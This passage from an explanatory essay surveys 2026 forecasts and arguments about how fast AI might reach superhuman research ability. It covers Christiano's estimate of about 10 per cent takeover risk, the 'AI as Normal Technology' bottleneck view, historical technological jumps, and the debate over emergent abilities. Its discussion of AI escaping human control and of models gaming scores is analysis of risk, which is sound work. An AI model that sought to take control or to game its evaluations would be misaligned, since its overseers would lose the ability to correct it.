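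Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. A company would choose such an AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder that Lifland had not expected until 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

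The biggest influence was an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The group inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. The inferred speed-up put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

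The group then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general ability on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
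| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Use a newer toy model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about a year and a half, which is close agreement for such different calculations, but the calculations are not independent. Several use Anthropic's own data or its employees' impressions, and METR's assessment covers the same company. If that evidence overstates how much AI helps, many of the dates are too early. Some dates could also be too late, because the methods behind them extend recent trends without allowing for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

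The earliest date needs the most caution. It comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model three months earlier, so it depends on how the model behaves at the edge of its range. The date is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up, of 1.2 times, in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Changing one assumption can move the forecast by well over a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the group's model by separating two kinds of research taste. One is skill at finding small experiments whose results carry over to large training runs, which AI can practise because the results are easy to measure. The other is skill at telling whether a good score reflects real-world usefulness, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the group assumes, the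 model forecasts that AI will be better than top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the forecast moves to February 2029.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

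### Christiano's 2026 forecast

In November 2026, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He puts the risk of AI taking control from people in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

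He describes a continuous process in which AI does more and more of the work of AI development, quickly increasing both the amount and the quality of the research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he cited METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, did a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra found that a naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year, provided that each speed-up leads to further ones.

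This is less of a reversal than it may seem. Even as the leading defender of gradual progress, Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-third chance, as Alexander noted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano could have described much the same world ten years earlier, apart from the dates. The forecast also leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. But if it arrives within a year, that would be very hard to reconcile with what Christiano expected in 2018.

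### Testing the 2018 prediction

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent, output rises by only about 13 per cent in four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 with growth still near that rate, AI would not have transformed the economy first.

Strictly, even that would not settle the test, because the test depends on economic growth, not on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose growth is 3 per cent for two years, then 30 per cent, then 46 per cent. Output has doubled in four years, so a doubling in the fifth year would still count as a slow takeoff. If growth went straight from 3 per cent to 100 per cent, the takeoff would fail the test. AI Impacts found that world output had almost always passed similar tests using periods of various lengths.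 The only apparent exceptions came before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are little more than guesses.

The test might also never produce a result. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they think economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. At those rates, output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so a world economy growing no faster would not double in one year or in four.

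Still, if superintelligence came while growth was ordinary, the prediction behind the test would have failed. Christiano's first premise would have held, since weaker systems would have existed all along, each only a little worse than the next, but his second would have been wrong because those systems would not have had nearly as large an effect on the world.

Even without a sudden jump in capabilities, fast progress could make AI dangerous before much of the economy has adapted to it. A company can use a better AI in its own research within days, but a hospital or a construction firm may need years to reorganise its work around one. If the whole rise in capabilities takes a year, much of the economy will still be adapting to the systems available at the start of that year. Patel reports Christiano's argument that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people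 to control. Such a system could become dangerous without a long economic boom first. Christiano also says there is "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

Economic output may also respond late because the remaining human work holds it back. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. If AI did a share *f* of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the job would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of it would double the speed, automating 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent a hundred times as fast. Because most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, an economy that worked like this could speed up abruptly at the end even if AI learned one task at a time.

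Output is therefore a poor guide to whether capability has grown continuously. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra proposes another measure of AI's effects. The measure is the number of years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but worry little about catastrophe believe this number will stay low.

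### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought ask readers to imagine a century of technological progress within a decade. If events moved about ten times faster, the 23 years between the first atomic bomb test and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to a little over two years.

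AI could speed up research tenfold while elections, court cases and treaty negotiations took as long as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss problems beyond loss of control over AI, including new weapons, ways for a small group to seize power, and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. Society normally deals with such problems through long debate and trial and error, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for either. AI that reliably served human aims could solve some of these problems, but others would arrive before such AI existed.

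## The case for slow progress held back by bottlenecks

A third group of researchers expects AI to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Most of them accept that AI systems are improving quickly and that companies already use AI to build better AI. But they argue that a new ability changes little until someone turns it into a product and hospitals, law firms and factories reorganise their work around it. Some also doubt that the feedback from using AI in AI research is strong enough to cause runaway progress even inside a laboratory, which is a logically independent argument.

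### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in 2008, in posts that he and Yudkowsky later republished. He imagines a venture capitalist reading the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

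Tools have always helped people improve other tools, and in Hanson's view this contributes to ordinary growth. Sometimes a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but these bursts usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history have been large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate.

Engelbart's team came closest to trying the UberTool plan. By 1968 it had shown the public video conferencing, email and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better even if it could have traveled forward in time to see modern software. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users.

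If AI ability consists of many separate pieces like this, one team is unlikely to find them all first. According to Hanson, a lead tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier, and to shrink when firms buy from one another, share standards and can see what their rivals are doing. Our form of life seems to have gained such a large lead that it eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily now.

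Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument. One of his premises is that AI breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) identified this premise by using language models to extract the premises of arguments about AI from podcast interviews.

This is a better argument against one team taking over than against fast progress. If ideas leak between ten companies, all ten may advance quickly together, and a world that has had three bursts of growth could have a fourth. The leading group is also small. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but does not expect it to cause a fast takeoff. Even so, his *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the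 resources to build the next ones.

### Invention, application and adoption

The best-known current version of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, although both transformed society. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and might become superintelligent.

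In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains the idea using research on how earlier technologies spread. With electricity, invention meant discovering the principles of electromagnetism, and innovation meant turning those principles into useful products such as lamps and motors. Then people had to adopt the products and change how they worked. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. For AI, the equivalents might be a better language model, a tool that uses it to check contracts, and a law firm that changes who does the checking and who answers for mistakes.

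Each stage moves at its own speed and needs contact with the real world. A high score on a test of legal questions, for example, may be weak evidence of how well a model does legal work. A company can train a driving system on recorded journeys, but it has to put cars on the road to find out how the system handles rare situations, and it can't safely put many there until the system is reliable. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to train its staff and satisfy regulators, and a more intelligent model does little to shorten either job.

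Luuk (2026) models this mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence, β, is the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a test succeeds is β + (1 − β)*r*.

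Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests and an agent with a β of 0.9 in 91 per cent, so the second makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed nine times, the ratio of the two β values. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when the work was digital and 902 when it was physical, mostly because each physical test took a hundred times as long.

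We can infer little about real AI from the ceiling of nine, because it follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His scale stops at 1, and his definition doesn't let a more intelligent agent invent a quicker test or replace an experiment with a simulation. The difference between slow and fast tests matters more. A drug trial takes months whoever designs it, but a small machine-learning experiment may take an hour. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital.

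#### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so their case depends less on the speed of research. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that society has many chances to shape AI's effects and needs to worry less about how fast capabilities grow. They apply this reasoning even to AI that improves itself, and they reject fast takeoff scenarios.

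Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth or predictable future. Few people foresaw that flattering chatbots might contribute to what the press calls "AI psychosis", while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, did not happen. They also point to a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to describe the world of 2026. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society mostly were not.

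The argument is weakest where development and deployment overlap, as when a company sets thousands of AI agents to work on its own research. No customer or regulator has to approve this use, so the limits they might impose apply only if the company adopts them itself.

In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan allowed for this problem, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. When Anthropic published figures two months later on how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan warned against taking them as evidence of an intelligence explosion. Automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

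Narayanan expects something similar in research, with AI taking over any task that people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He thinks this bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. Full recursive self-improvement, with AI running the whole loop, could remove those points of contact, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. He quotes a statement in which OpenAI agrees that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. So this version of the slow view is partly a recommendation. People remain a bottleneck only while companies choose to keep them in the process, and competition gives companies a reason to remove them.

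### The strength of the loop

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most systematic case against the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating until AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that the claim that this will happen is strong and needs strong evidence, and that experience of research mostly counts against it. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. A single stage that cannot speed up will hold back all the others, and growth eventually meets physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

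Thorstad finds the opposing arguments weak. Chalmers, for instance, relies on the idea that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. The computing pioneer Alan Turing could design far better machines than an average person could, but that comparison covers only a small range of intelligence and gives little reason to expect the same return through many rounds of improvement.

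One reply is that ideas can get harder to find without stopping the acceleration. Davidson's takeoff model includes this effect and still produces a takeoff lasting a few years, because research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI can do, the next one arrives in two-thirds of the time. If it increases that amount by only 50%, the next one takes a third longer. Thorstad's point about difficulty is therefore not enough to show whether progress will speed up or slow down without measurements of both rates.

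The growth also does not have to last long to be dangerous. If ten years of progress happened in one year and growth then slowed, this would fall short of the explosion Thorstad criticises, but governments could still fail to keep up. Thorstad and Yudkowsky place the burden of proof on opposite sides.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses data to estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. On a scale where 1 is just strong enough, he puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If each gain led to another a tenth to a fifth as large, a first improvement worth 100 units would produce 10 to 20 more, then another 1 to 4, and the total would level off at between 111 and 125. AI would help to improve AI, but the process would still depend on people supplying more money,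 chips and ideas.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the evidence behind Naam's view:

- According to OpenAI's data, AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- For the same reason, faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money.
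- AI progress has not yet visibly accelerated.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that a company could get round these limits by running enormous numbers of AI agents at once.

Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and the data are poor. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November using a different method. As Smith reports, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more resources than the last, and they inferred from an economic model that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

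### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo differ

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, falls between these sceptics and the forecasters who expect superintelligence almost immediately. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 less than half the probability Kokotajlo did, and he did not expect full automation until about 2040.

Erdil attributes most of the gap to their different views on a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, the stock of chips is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed. Better AI systems use those resources so much more efficiently that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it ends. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario.

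Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo also thinks, with less confidence, that progress would probably accelerate a lot after that. Today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove such weaknesses quickly, while Erdil sees them as a reason to expect a longer wait. So they disagree about whether AI must overcome these limits before it can transform research, or whether automated research would overcome them.

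They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both want a serious plan and think it is a mistake to antagonise China if a good outcome will require a global treaty. Neither considers the gap between their probabilities huge. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagree about how AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

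Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027. Erdil's forecast is slower but still ambitious. He expects that by the same date AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Patel's change of mind

Until recently, Dwarkesh Patel was a prominent sceptic of forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, and argued that AI's limited ability to learn made it much less productive at real jobs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

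The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has advanced fastest, because in both, researchers can check the results and a system can get far through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

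The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has so far automated proof, and that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while a company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why. Working through thousands of plausible ideas would therefore be far more valuable to a company than to mathematicians.

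*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several further objections from readers. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6, for example, can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. But Patel argues that AI wouldn't have to master such jobs before it could speed up AI research. If it became good enough at that research, it might make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems could learn the remaining jobs.

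Another reader, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a score that AI cannot raise by cheating. Patel thinks good scores already exist. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

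Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data this would require. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in any other field, so an AI that could replace them might be able to do it too.

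These answers are more convincing for the early stages of training than for the skills that employers want. A company can find out within hours how well a model predicts text, but it may need months to learn whether the model is a good lawyer. In ronbodkin's forecast, slow progress in judging real-world usefulness caused a 20-month delay. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a proof needs no experiments, whereas testing a new training method uses scarce chips, however clever the researcher is.

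### The sceptical case after the results of 2026

The results of 2026 have most weakened the claim that AI contributes almost nothing to its own development. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds, that every major breakthrough had come from people, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Less than a year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only light supervision. People still direct the process, so this is not the autonomous self-improvement El Louadi had in mind, but AI's contribution now goes far beyond brief experiments.

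El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns was weak even in 2025. It showed that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 in four years while research spending rose sharply. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

Later evidence also counts against Naam's claim that there was no visible acceleration. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of it, though Smith cautions that the assessment relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. Even if METR is right, Naam's central estimate could still be correct, because AI can speed up a company by giving its researchers a large boost without each gain leading to a bigger one. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to find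 that progress kept accelerating without ever-growing supplies of money and chips.

The argument that adoption will be slow has weakened much less. Even if AI can prove theorems, hospitals still have to retrain their staff and drug trials still take time. Patel's example of the video editor also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. But slow adoption limits only the effects of AI that depend on adoption, and slow change has its own dangers.

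*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. The year's results strongly support the direction that Kokotajlo and others predicted, with AI doing more of the research and overtaking people at more tasks, but they give much less support to any particular date. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the anxious, competitive culture of the leading laboratories amplifies every concern about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including late ones, since forecasters also tend to underestimate AI's abilities.

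More evidence about what AI can do today may not lead the two sides to agree. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

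## Would the first human-level systems be only slightly better than their predecessors?

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would approach human level. Christiano thought that AI systems would improve gradually on measures such as how long they take to do a task and how good the result is. Yudkowsky thought that above some level of ability things go "whooosh", as they did between early hominids and humans. Researchers can check these views against the history of other technologies and against measurements of AI systems, but in both cases the size of a step depends heavily on what people choose to measure.

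### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. At each point in a trend, the researchers extended the earlier data as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years ahead of that projection the next record was. They counted ten years as a discontinuity and a hundred as a large one. Grace called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

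Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and another five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of trend, but the trends were too short or noisy for this to mean much. The table gives six of the ten largest. The telegraph figures come from *Historic trends in technological progress*, the missile and flight figures from AI Impacts (2015), and the nuclear weapons figure from an earlier estimate by Grace (2015).

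| Event | What changed | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives went from about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about 4,500 times | About 6,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | A short message crossed in hours instead of more than a week | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Telegraph service resumed eight years after the first cable failed | 1,335 |
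| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | The trip from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | About 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The plane crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner | 351 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent for a sudden jump in a dangerous technology. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and received huge investment as soon as governments understood that they were possible. But the jump was in power for a given weight. Grace found that the first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so a trend in cost would have shown no jump, even though a single bomb could now destroy most of a city, as one did at Hiroshima.

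Some of the other jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Planes became faster every year after 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. When one could, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected all those years of improvement at once. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Similarly, anyone watching rockets improve in the 1950s could have predicted that weapons would suddenly cross oceans much faster. An AI system might likewise gain skills steadily but be of little use for unsupervised work until it became reliable enough, and then be useful for a great deal of it.

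Other jumps happened because somebody wanted an extreme product. The steamship *Great Eastern* was bigger than anyone needed and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Trends in product features like these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because companies compete to make systems that are useful overall and have less reason to sacrifice everything else for one measure.

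How far ahead of its time something appears also depends on the curve used for the trend. The size of British warships seemed to be growing hyperbolically, which means ever faster, on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. If ships in general followed such a curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of its time instead of 400. Forecasters who extend AI progress also have to choose a curve.

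#### How far the precedents apply

The researchers' sample of trends was not random, because they asked the public for examples and, Discover reported, offered between $50 and $500 for strong ones. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but Grace treats this share as at best an upper limit for an arbitrary trend. The bias is not entirely in one direction, because the group also found many discontinuities where it was not especially looking for them. Grace finished the project thinking large jumps were more common than expected, though still fairly rare.

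How rare large jumps are depends on whether they are measured against time or against progress. An average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would make a jump in AI during any particular decade very unlikely. But such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. If AI makes as much progress in a few years as other technologies made in centuries, the second figure is more relevant. Neither figure should simply be applied to AI as a probability.

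The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network famous for its advance in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking, but it suggests that developers who see a jump in AI should expect the next improvements to come faster too.

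### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models seemed for a while to offer direct evidence of jumps. As developers make these models larger and train them with more computing power, the models generally get smoothly better at predicting text. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

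Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the original tests often gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. When researchers instead measured how much probability a model gave to each correct piece of text, the same models improved smoothly and predictably.

For example, suppose an arithmetic question has a 30-digit answer, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves the chance that a model gets any one digit wrong. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is the accuracy per digit raised to the thirtieth power.

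| Training compute | Chance that a digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Below 0.001% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 69% |

The first tenfold increase brings the largest gain in accuracy per digit, but a teacher who marks only complete answers would hardly notice it and would see the fourth model as a breakthrough. Suppose a model always answers a question with the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. If it assigns 45 per cent to the right answer and 55 per cent to a wrong one, it fails that question every time, while a successor that assigns 55 per cent to the right answer passes every time.

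This is a good argument that people could often see new abilities coming if they used finer measures, but a weaker argument that the abilities will arrive gradually. Somebody who needs all 30 digits to open a lock has no use for 29, so the coarse score is the right one for judging when the change matters.

Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones, so the average stayed flat. Performance on the easy questions then dipped for a while, and when it began to rise again, the average rose sharply. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict roughly where the rise would begin and how well larger models would do after it, so the jump had detectable precursors.

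Whether an ability is called emergent can also depend on which models researchers have tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if researchers had only ever used large models, they would have had no small-model failures for comparison and would have reported no emergent abilities. Many abilities also improve smoothly with size, while a few get worse and some never rise above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still compares emergence to a phase transition, like water freezing, and stresses that it is hard to predict from smaller models.

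The size of the step to human level depends in practice on how far apart developers space their systems. A company that went straight from the second model in the table to the fifth would see complete answers rise from 0.1 per cent to 47 per cent in one release. The new system would be far better than its predecessor, even though the underlying curve was smooth.

### What the capability measures show

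A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near the bottom or all score near the top, so researchers who want to track a long trend have to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined this index and three other measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models,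 which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

This looks like the pattern Grace noticed, a step up together with a new rate of progress. Over time, however, the faster rate accounts for most of the gain. At two or three times the old pace, each year brings what used to be two or three years' worth of progress, and no system has to be far ahead of the last. Several accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the researchers could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

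WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on such conditions, which may be why a single straight line fitted the results best. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch's researchers warn that other skills may not have sped up as much.

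Later models kept up the pace. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the capabilities index, above the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The new record was above that trend, but its five-point lead equals only about four months of progress at that rate, far less than a jump of many years.

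Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether a rise of five points is a big step, because AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each additional degree means the same amount of extra heat. A small gain in ability can produce a big gain in a benchmark score, or the reverse. Measuring how long rivals took to catch up avoids this problem. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Neither company's public model was therefore far ahead of what the other could build, although both may have had better models in private.

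#### Time horizons

METR's measure is meant to make ability easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and an AI system usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

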